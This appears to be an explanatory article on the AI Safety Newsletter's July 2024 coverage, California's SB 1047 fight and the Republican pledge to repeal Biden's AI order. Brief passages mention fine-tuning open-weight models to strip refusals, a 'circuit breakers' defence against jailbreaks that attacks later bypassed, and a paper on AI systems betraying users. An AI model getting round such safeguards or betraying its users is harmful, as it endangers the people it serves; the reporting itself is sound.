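# The AI Safety Newsletter in July 2024: Llama 3.1, the Republican platform and the fight over SB 1047

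## The newsletter and its two issues of July 2024

The *AI Safety Newsletter* is a free publication about developments in artificial intelligence and their risks. Its publisher, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is a San Francisco nonprofit that does safety research, works to increase the number of safety researchers and argues for safety standards. Dan Hendrycks founded and directs CAIS. Two issues came out in July 2024, number 38 on the 9th and number 39 on the 29th. Around the same time, venture capital firms were fighting SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Meta released Llama 3.1, a language model that anyone could download. The two issues gave these events very unequal space, and CAIS had a stake in the fight over SB 1047.

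The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023) was fifteen months old in July 2024; the earliest entry in its forum archive dates from 10 April 2023. Issues came out almost weekly in summer 2023, then about every two weeks, and by mid-2024 about every three weeks. Corin Katzke took over the writing from Aidan O'Gara in May 2024. The podcast feed, which carries a narrated version of each issue, credits number 38 to Katzke, Alexa Pan, Julius Simonelli and Hendrycks, and adds Andrew Zeng for number 39.

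Every issue opens with the line "No technical background required." Two or three brief stories follow, with the main points in bold, and then a long list of links with a line or two on each. The format has stayed the same, though some of its writers have changed. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, from September 2025, Katzke announced plans to leave for law school. Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks now put out an issue every two weeks, and the archive had reached number 86 by 24 November 2026.

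### Weights, fine-tuning and compute

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training, and a program that uses them to predict text. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch how customers use the model, change it, or switch it off. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. The developer can't monitor, change, or switch off the copies other people hold.

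Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to remove the refusals its developer had trained in. Any law that holds developers responsible for their models therefore has to specify who is responsible for a copy that someone else has altered.

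Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. SB 1047, as it stood in July 2024, set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, about 17 times as many, and also required a training cost of more than $100 million.

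Lawmakers had practical reasons to identify models by training compute. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. A high threshold also exempts small companies and nearly all academic work. Compute also tracks ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* described a CAIS study that gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on common tests. The score had a 96.5% correlation with the logarithm of training compute, which means that each tenfold increase in compute went with roughly the same increase in ability. In the same study, more capable models did worse on safety tests of weaponisation risk, one of the dangers that SB 1047's drafters had in mind.

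That is good evidence that compute was a rough way to sort models in 2024, though it came from an organisation whose advocacy arm was backing a bill with a compute threshold. Any such threshold also becomes outdated as better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported a more basic objection from opponents, who thought the bill should have focused on how people use models instead of regulating the models.

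### Number 38: a court ruling, a defence and China's chips

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #38* led with the Supreme Court's decision to overrule *Chevron*, the 1984 precedent under which judges deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The newsletter concluded that lawmakers should now pass AI-specific laws that explicitly give regulators discretion, and offered SB 1047 as an example. This was an odd example because the argument concerned the powers of federal agencies, which a California statute does not expand.

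The newsletter next described "circuit breakers", a defence against users who trick a model into harmful answers. Developers train the model on examples of forbidden and permitted behaviour, so that internal activity leading toward a harmful answer instead produces a refusal or incoherent text. The method cut harmful outputs by 87% in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and harmful actions by AI agents by 83 to 84%, while reducing general performance by less than 1%. Researchers have since found attacks that get past it, as they have with other defences, and the writers had warned that no single approach was likely to be a permanent solution.

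The third story covered conflicting signs about China's chip industry. Shanghai Wusheng Semiconductor, a $2.5 billion company, had gone bankrupt, and 10,900 semiconductor-related companies had closed in 2023, nearly twice as many as in 2022. Since early 2023, 23 chip companies had withdrawn plans to list on the stock market. But the Chinese government had raised $47.5 billion in May for the third phase of its chip investment fund. The US Treasury had drafted rules to ban some American investments in Chinese AI and require notice of others. The story left open which of these forces would prevail.

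The campaign against SB 1047 was already loud, but it appeared only in the list of links. One of the eighteen items linked to an article on opposition from Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and to a reply by Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill. Wiener also addressed his reply to Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that was fighting the bill, but neither July issue mentioned Y Combinator.

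### Number 39: the election and a wet floor

By 29 July Donald Trump had chosen Senator J.D. Vance as his running mate, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39* led with a story on what a second Trump administration might mean for AI policy. The story takes up just over four and a half of the narrated version's twelve minutes. It devotes about seventy words to the Republican pledge to repeal Biden's order, quoting the party platform and inferring that a Trump administration might roll back reporting and safety testing requirements.

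Vance had accused large technology companies of exaggerating AI's risks to win rules that would hold back competitors, and he had defended open-weight models as a guard against left-wing bias. But he had praised the antitrust work of Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and the newsletter took this to mean that he opposed "Big Tech" more than he opposed regulation. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, were planning large donations to Trump's political action committees and had named Biden's order as one reason. Other Trump allies wanted a faster military build-up of AI and were drafting an order to review "burdensome regulations". The newsletter ended by arguing that AI safety should stay bipartisan, citing export controls on chips, which the Trump and Biden administrations had both tightened, and a poll in which majorities of both parties preferred a careful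 approach over a race.

Number 39 reported that the Republicans meant to rescind Biden's executive order, but it did not mention SB 1047, the state bill that supporters saw as a more durable version of the order. The bill is missing even from the passage on the founders of a16z, whose firm was leading the public opposition to it. Hendrycks had himself linked the bill to the order. In remarks to Bloomberg that Goldman repeated on 15 July, he said companies were already doing safety testing to comply with the order, and that the bill would turn this into law, "as opposed to an executive order that's rescindable by some future administration."

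The other story introduced safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards and managing risk, through a chapter of CAIS's own textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*. It splits risk into four factors, with a wet floor as the example:

- Exposure is the number of people who walk across the floor while it is wet.
- Probability is the likelihood that one of them slips.
- Severity is the force of the fall.
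- Vulnerability is how easily the person who falls gets hurt, which may depend on age or bone density.

Reducing any of the four factors reduces the risk. Preventative measures reduce exposure and probability, for example with a barrier around the puddle or a rougher surface. Protective measures reduce severity and vulnerability once something has gone wrong. The writers thought prevention generally more effective but wanted both, because every safeguard has weaknesses and several layers together cover more of them. They also warned that some causes of accidents, such as an organisation's attitude to safety, affect a whole system and do not appear as a link in a chain of events. They added that rare disasters, including kinds nobody has thought of, account for a large share of average risk, so an analyst who leaves them out will get the total badly wrong.

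Llama 3.1 got only two sentences among the seventeen links, although the newsletter called it the largest open-weight model in the world and the first with frontier capabilities, meaning abilities close to those of the best models of the day. The newsletter also linked to a post by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in favour of "open source" models.

The newsletter carried a story on SB 1047 in number 31, in February, and made the bill its lead story in number 40, on 21 August, where it took up more than four of the fourteen minutes. The newsletter therefore covered the bill near its introduction and again shortly before the final vote, but carried almost nothing on it during the weeks when the opposition organised.

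### What CAIS had at stake

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy organisation linked to CAIS, was one of three co-sponsors of SB 1047. The others were Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that CAIS had set up the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, were asking for help, and that a charity could not do as much direct policy work.

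People disagreed about how much of the bill came from CAIS. Wiener said in the Columbia Journalism Review of August 2024 that he wrote it with input from the centre. Calvin said the fund gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Pirate Wires (2024), an online publication that argued the critics' case, said the fund had written the bill "in all but name". Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, wrote that Hendrycks played a big role in drafting it. By all of these accounts, CAIS was reporting on a bill it had helped to shape.

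The sharper dispute in July was over Hendrycks's possible financial interest in SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the largest models. He had co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI models, and it launched publicly on 16 July, a week after issue 38 appeared. Critics accused him of promoting a law that would create customers for his company.

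Hendrycks replied on X that the bill's audits resembled those of the accountancy firm PwC. He wrote that they would check whether a developer had done what it said it would do, not whether its testing was good enough, and that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer them. Pirate Wires argued that such an auditor would still need test data, which Gray Swan's product Shade could supply. It also noted that Hendrycks now called himself an adviser, while the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". Its editors corrected an earlier statement that the bill would let a new state agency designate the auditors.

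On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor. Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, an admirer, put the value of the shares at about $20 million, though the company had launched only nine days before the announcement.

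The critics were right that Hendrycks had a financial incentive. A law that requires large developers to test their models benefits firms that sell tests, whoever does the auditing. Hendrycks's reply about PwC did not address this, but giving up his shares did. The critics had much less support for their claims about his motive, as the Pirate Wires article contains no evidence that he shaped any provision to suit Gray Swan.

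The newsletter disclosed none of this in July. When number 38 came out, Hendrycks was one of its listed authors, a co-author of the circuit-breakers paper and a part-owner of Gray Swan. The issue called the work "a new paper" and did not say who wrote it. Number 39, published four days after the divestment, listed Gray Swan's launch as industry news and quoted the company's description of its products, but left out Hendrycks and the dispute. The next item reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the world's largest supercomputer. It did not mention that Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser, on a salary of $1 a year.

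The writers were sometimes more open about CAIS's involvement. In number 40 they attributed the benchmark study to CAIS researchers, and in number 74, from June 2026, Hiscott introduced a paper on AI systems that betray their users as CAIS's own. They were less consistent about SB 1047. Number 40 mentioned the co-sponsorship in half a sentence, which was easy enough to miss that one reader suggested in the comments that the writers make CAIS's part in the bill clear. They gave it a full sentence in number 42, after the governor's veto. A year later, in number 63, they described the bill's defeat without mentioning the co-sponsorship.

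## The campaign against SB 1047 and its outcome

The California Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. Organised opposition then grew while the bill was before the state Assembly, and each side accused the other of misdescribing it. Most of these disputes can be settled by reading the 3 July 2024 version of the bill, which was current when both July issues of the newsletter came out.

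### The bill as it stood on 3 July

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million, or if someone made it by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change both operation thresholds, but not the $100 million figure.

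The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious wrongdoing by an AI system acting with little human oversight. A developer had these main duties:

- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to carry out a full shutdown, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name specific tests and give "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
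- Before release, it had to assess the model and add reasonable safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.
- Within 30 days of release, and every year afterwards, a senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.
- It had to report safety incidents to the Frontier Model Division within 72 hours, and from 2028 hire an outside auditor every year.

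For violations from 2026 onwards, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In its June analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the requirements "not onerous", partly because the large developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments.

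### The campaign from June to August

On 6 June, the a16z podcast episode *California’s Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024) described the bill as "the tip of the iceberg", with more than 600 pieces of AI legislation circulating in the United States. An edited version, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), followed on 19 June and argued for "zero liability at the model layer", so that the law would pursue people who misuse models rather than developers. Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, asked listeners to call their Assembly members and urge a no vote. The firm also put up a campaign website, according to From the New World's *Bloomers 5 SB 1047 support update*, written by an opponent of the bill.

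Y Combinator joined the campaign on 21 June, when Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported on a letter signed by more than 140 AI startup founders. The accelerator's head of public policy called the letter the voice of "Little Tech" and said it had come together in less than 48 hours. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, the founders wanted responsibility to rest with people who abuse the tools, because developers often cannot predict how others will use a model.

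Meta objected on more technical grounds. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described a five-page letter in which Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) quoted him telling lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported Google's warning that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Researchers were split, and Fortune (2024) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the supporters and Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, among the critics.

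On 1 July Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, accused both firms of distorting the bill. He added that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving it, and that the large laboratories had already promised the White House they would do the testing the bill required. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9–1 the next day.

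Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, took a middle position on 23 July with a letter headed "support if amended". It wanted every large developer to publish a safety protocol but did not want the state to decide what the protocol contained. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had exposed many ambiguities. The company feared that officials would write mistaken practices into law. It proposed instead that the state hold a developer liable if a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe.

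a16z (2024) answered Wiener on 2 August in a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, which was more careful than the firm's podcast. Besides the disputes below, it argued that the bill burdened interstate commerce in breach of the US Constitution, and that federal law already criminalised bioweapons and large cyberattacks. It also caught a gap in the drafting. Wiener had written that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, but its definition of a developer had no such condition.

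### Perjury and prison

The founders' letter falsely claimed that the perjury penalty could put developers in jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". As Wiener pointed out, perjury requires knowingly swearing to something untrue, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong would not qualify. Only the officer who signed the certification could have faced the penalty.

By August a16z accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" on this, but made a narrower objection. The officer would have to swear to an assessment of how much harm a model might reasonably cause and of the risk that the safety protocol would fail. The firm argued that nobody could know either precisely, so lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable danger and the state would learn very little from the certifications. This is a reasonable criticism of how certification would have worked, but it does not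 support the claim about jail.

The podcast had also said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for harm. The bill required reasonable assurance, which it defined as something short of "full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) said that the points opponents had misrepresented included this standard, the meaning of perjury, the "kill switch" and the range of developers covered.

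### Startups and derivatives

Wiener said the bill did not cover startups. a16z replied that it did, because the bill set no minimum size or cost for "covered model derivatives", a term that included slightly modified copies. On a16z's reading, the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way.

The definition of "developer" contradicts this. A developer was someone who trained a covered model from the start, or who fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A startup that adapted a downloaded model with fewer operations had none of a developer's duties. The company that had trained the original model was responsible for the derivative.

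a16z also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold. It had applied the fine-tuning figure to models trained from scratch, for which the figure was 10^26, and Wiener said no publicly released model had reached that. Midha's argument that better algorithms would bring many more models under the bill was also mistaken, since models that needed fewer operations would drop out of its scope. Cheaper computing would let more companies reach 10^26 operations, but the $100 million condition would then exclude them.

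The firm's claim that some startups are rich was stronger. Several companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to train models, and any that spent that much on a single large training run would have been covered. In July, the fine-tuning rule also had no minimum cost, only a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, reaching that threshold would cost about $30 million, far more than most startups could spend. But the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the threshold from 2027.

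### The shutdown duty and open weights

Opponents said the "kill switch" requirement amounted to a ban on open-weight models, because no developer can turn off copies on other people's computers. Wiener answered that the requirement covered only models still in the developer's control.

The bill defined "full shutdown" as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". a16z pointed out that "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, and concluded that a developer had to be able to stop the covered model wherever it was running. But the bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the shutdown duty did not cover downloaded copies outside the developer's control. Wiener had the better reading, though it depended on a definition in another subdivision, and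 the legislature later rewrote the phrase.

Meta's complaint about open models had more substance than the argument over the switch. Several other duties covered derivatives, with no stated exception for those outside the developer's control. The developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, take reasonable steps to stop them causing critical harm, and make their actions traceable as far as reasonably possible. These duties were harder to meet for a company that publishes its weights, because it would have to anticipate what strangers might do by fine-tuning them. The bill allowed open-weight releases but made the largest ones legally riskier than closed ones.

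### Lawsuits before a catastrophe

Wiener also made a serious error. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill did set conditions on some remedies, but they fell far short of requiring a catastrophe. A court could order the shutdown or deletion of a model only if it had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

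From 2026, the Attorney General could have sought the penalties of 10% and 30% for any breach of a developer's duties, including a badly written protocol, even if no one had been hurt. The version of the bill current when Wiener wrote his letter also allowed this. Three weeks after the letter, Anthropic accurately objected that the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". It asked the legislature to allow suits before any harm only where a company had failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, had lied about it, or had created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

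### What the polls measured

Supporters of the bill cited polls throughout the summer. In May, the lobbying arm of CAIS, a co-sponsor, commissioned a poll of 800 likely California voters from David Binder Research (2024). It found 77% support, and 66% of those surveyed did not trust technology companies to focus adequately on safety.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, polled 1,000 Californians on 9 July. AIPI (2024) reported that 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were unsure. Republicans supported it by 44% to 33%. The question mentioned safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, then gave arguments from both sides, including the claim that supporters were "fear mongering". After Anthropic's letter, AIPI's *Poll* found 65% for the bill as written and 25% against.

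The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a survey with the opposite result. Bold Decision's *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024) questioned 1,005 likely voters between 9 and 12 August and found 28% in support of the bill and 46% opposed. Respondents also preferred federal to state action on AI, by 51% to 25%. Teri Olle, who directed one of the bill's co-sponsors, told The American Prospect that the questions were leading and that the Chamber "still couldn't muster a majority opposition".

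A gap this large reflects the questions more than voters' views, since most voters had probably never read the bill. The best evidence is a poll that AIPI's director worded with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that more than six in ten were in favour. In September, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported higher support, but among voters nationwide. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), which put the question to 1,136 people, described the bill as a requirement to test for dangers such as biological weapons and to add "reasonable safeguards".

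### Amendments, votes and veto

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11–3, with amendments that met many of Anthropic's requests. The version that the California Legislature finally passed differed from the July text in these ways:

| Provision | 3 July | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly certification | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no mention of perjury |
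| Frontier Model Division | Created | Dropped; an existing agency took over some powers |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
| Full shutdown | "A covered model" | "A covered model controlled by a developer" |
| 10% and 30% penalties | Any violation by a developer | Only violations causing harm or imminent risk |
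| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The amendments addressed a16z's complaints about perjury, cheap fine-tuning and the wording of the shutdown duty. The state could still act before a disaster, because the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction over a violation that had harmed nobody. The legislature also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

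In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill could "meaningfully improve" society's ability to prevent serious risks from AI. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) explained that the company remained uneasy about the Government Operations Agency, which could now set binding requirements for auditors. The other opponents continued to oppose the bill. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against it the next day.

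The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 30–9 the next day, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He was concerned about which models the bill covered, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin’* (2024). In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings.

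Taken at face value, Newsom's first argument pointed towards a law covering more models, which was close to the opposite of a16z's complaint that the bill would catch too many small companies. In *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, Lovely reported that a16z had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. The hiring gave the firm access to the governor, but it does not show why he vetoed the bill.

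### SB 53 and the laws that followed

In December 2024, Martin Casado, an a16z partner who had been among the bill's loudest critics, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation on regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*), but the industry kept lobbying. After the veto, Newsom had convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating the most advanced models, and Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53. The state Senate passed it 37–0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025, *Artificial intelligence models*).

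SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047. Wiener had removed the most disputed provision, liability for catastrophic harm, but Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported that AI companies were lobbying against the bill. It also lacked the earlier bill's shutdown duty and yearly outside audit, and it capped fines at $1 million per violation. It mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That was close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, and the company endorsed the bill, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

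New York adopted its own law on advanced AI the same year, and Illinois followed in July 2026. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) quoted Beauclarine Thomas, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, calling the Illinois measure "the strongest AI safety bill". Massachusetts was then considering its own rules, and most voters there wanted the state to lead rather than wait for other states or Congress. One advocate of regulation said that officials would eventually need the power to block unsafe behaviour and that none of the state bills yet provided it. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General ask a court to shut down a model that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

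## The Republican pledge to repeal Biden's AI order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Presidents use executive orders to direct how federal agencies use powers they already have, and any later president can cancel them. Biden's order ran to about 110 pages and covered subjects including patents, schools and civil rights. The part that mattered most to developers of the largest models was a short passage requiring them to report to the government.

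### What the order required

The order's text, in the Federal Register (2023), applied this duty to "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such use. A company developing one, or planning to, had to tell the government:

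- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from attack;
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

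Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Biden used the law to demand information, but his order didn't set a standard that models had to pass or give any official the power to stop a release.

The order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidance, including procedures for red-team testing. NIST's new AI Safety Institute took on part of this work.

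Much of this was in place by the time of the Republican convention. In January 2024 the White House (2024) announced that the Commerce Department had used the Act to compel reports from developers. On 26 July the White House (2024) said that agencies had finished every 270-day task on schedule. NIST had published its final framework for managing the risks of generative AI, and the institute had released draft guidelines on preventing misuse. The Energy Department was testing models for risks to critical infrastructure, and the government had hired more than 200 AI specialists. FedScoop noted that agencies had not made all of this work public.

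### Two sentences in the platform

At a rally in late 2023, Trump had promised to repeal the order, according to Defense One (2024). The Republican Party platform committee approved the pledge on 8 July 2024, the day before issue 38 of the newsletter came out, and the convention adopted it on 15 July. The party promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and, in its place, to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

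The party did not say whether developers would still have to report their test results, or what would happen to the AI Safety Institute. It also did not propose any rules to replace the ones it meant to abolish. Trump's long acceptance speech did not explain "human flourishing" either, as the Center for AI Policy's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) noted.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told TIME that repeal would feel like "going back to ground zero", while a trade group for large technology companies welcomed it. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, blamed Biden for making AI a partisan issue by acting alone when Congress had been moving towards legislation. TIME also noted that repeal might change little at first, because the leading companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul to share safety-test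 information voluntarily.

### Number 39 on the people around Trump

The platform contained so little on AI that issue 39 examined the views of Trump's running mate, donors and allies. J.D. Vance had made his complaint about large technology companies at a Senate hearing on 11 July, where he worried that rules passed under pressure from them would work "to the advantage of those incumbents", as quoted by VentureBeat. In February, at an event co-hosted by Y Combinator, he had called Lina Khan "the best person within the Biden administration", according to Roll Call (2024). The newsletter's distinction between opposing "Big Tech" and opposing regulation was weak, because both positions came from the same distrust of large companies, and someone with that distrust can oppose almost any kind of AI rule.

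Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz explained their support for Trump in a 90-minute podcast on 16 July. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reported three main reasons: taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. Andreessen's "final straw" was Biden's proposal for a 25% yearly tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold. He thought it would make startups unworkable, because founders would have to keep selling shares to pay it. On AI, he said Biden's order would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies able to run the largest computers. He exaggerated, since the order required the owners of such computers to report them but did not require anyone to get permission.

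Besides the AI order, the newsletter mentioned Andreessen and Horowitz's cryptocurrency investments and Trump's expiring tax cuts. It left out the tax proposal that Andreessen said had made up his mind, which made AI look more important to his choice than it was. It also quoted Horowitz's description of the firm as "non-partisan, one issue voters" without a date. He published that line in *Politics and the Future* (Horowitz, 2023), seven months before the endorsement.

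Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political action committee, and Andreessen gave another $844,600 to the campaign and the party, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024). Carson and McBride (2024) reported in *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* that by October Horowitz was also planning a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris, whom he had known for years.

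Number 39 cited a draft order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" as its evidence on military AI. According to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024), staff of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank run by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft. The institute said it was not its official position, and the campaign replied that only Trump or his authorised staff could announce policy. The newsletter mentioned neither statement, and it left out the part of the draft most relevant to AI safety, a plan for "industry-led" agencies that would evaluate AI models.

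The newsletter closed by arguing for bipartisanship, citing a poll by AIPI, the think tank that also polled Californians on SB 1047. According to TIME, AIPI surveyed 1,040 Americans in late June, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. In each party, 75% preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. The newsletter did not name AIPI or mention that the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal few people would oppose.

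### The Chevron ruling and the case for a statute

Number 38 had covered a different change in federal power, the end of *Chevron* deference. Until the Supreme Court's ruling of 28 June 2024, judges had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they thought another reading was better. They now decide for themselves what such a law means.

The newsletter's call for AI-specific laws was sound at the federal level. Agencies had relied on *Chevron* to fill gaps in laws using their technical expertise and to apply old laws to new industries, and AI regulators would need to do both. If Congress wanted an agency to decide what counts as a "frontier model", it would now have to say so explicitly.

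Biden's order would have been a good example of the problem, because the Commerce Department was applying a 1950 law to AI training. A company that challenged the reporting duty in court would have had a better chance after the ruling. Number 38 used SB 1047 as its example instead. The bill showed how to draft such a law, since it defined covered models by number and explicitly let a state office change the operation thresholds. But the ruling did not affect that office, because California's courts have their own rules for reviewing state agencies.

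The bill's backers had a better argument, that a state law would survive a change of president. Wiener told Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, that "any executive order can be changed by any president". Hendrycks made the same point to Bloomberg in July. They were right that the order was fragile, but Hendrycks understated how much the bill would change by describing it as existing testing turned into law. Biden had asked for reports, while SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and let the state seek large penalties.

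Quach warned in June 2024 that there would be a gap in regulation if SB 1047 failed and Trump scrapped the order. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Trump repealed the order less than four months later. From then until SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, neither the federal government nor California required developers to report on the most serious risks of their models.

### The repeal and what survived it

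Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The revocation was item (ggg) in a long list within another order, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register (2025), which directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan. The phrase "human flourishing" reappeared among its aims, again without a definition.

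The plan came out on 23 July 2025 with about ninety recommendations, according to O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Issues Executive Orders* (2025). Fortune (2025) traced its ideas to the technology figures who had backed Trump's campaign. The All-In podcast co-hosted the launch. One of its presenters, David Sacks, had held a fundraiser for Trump in 2024.

The compulsory reports ended along with Biden's order, but voluntary testing continued. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST. CAISI has agreements with major developers to test their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traced this process to the Biden administration.

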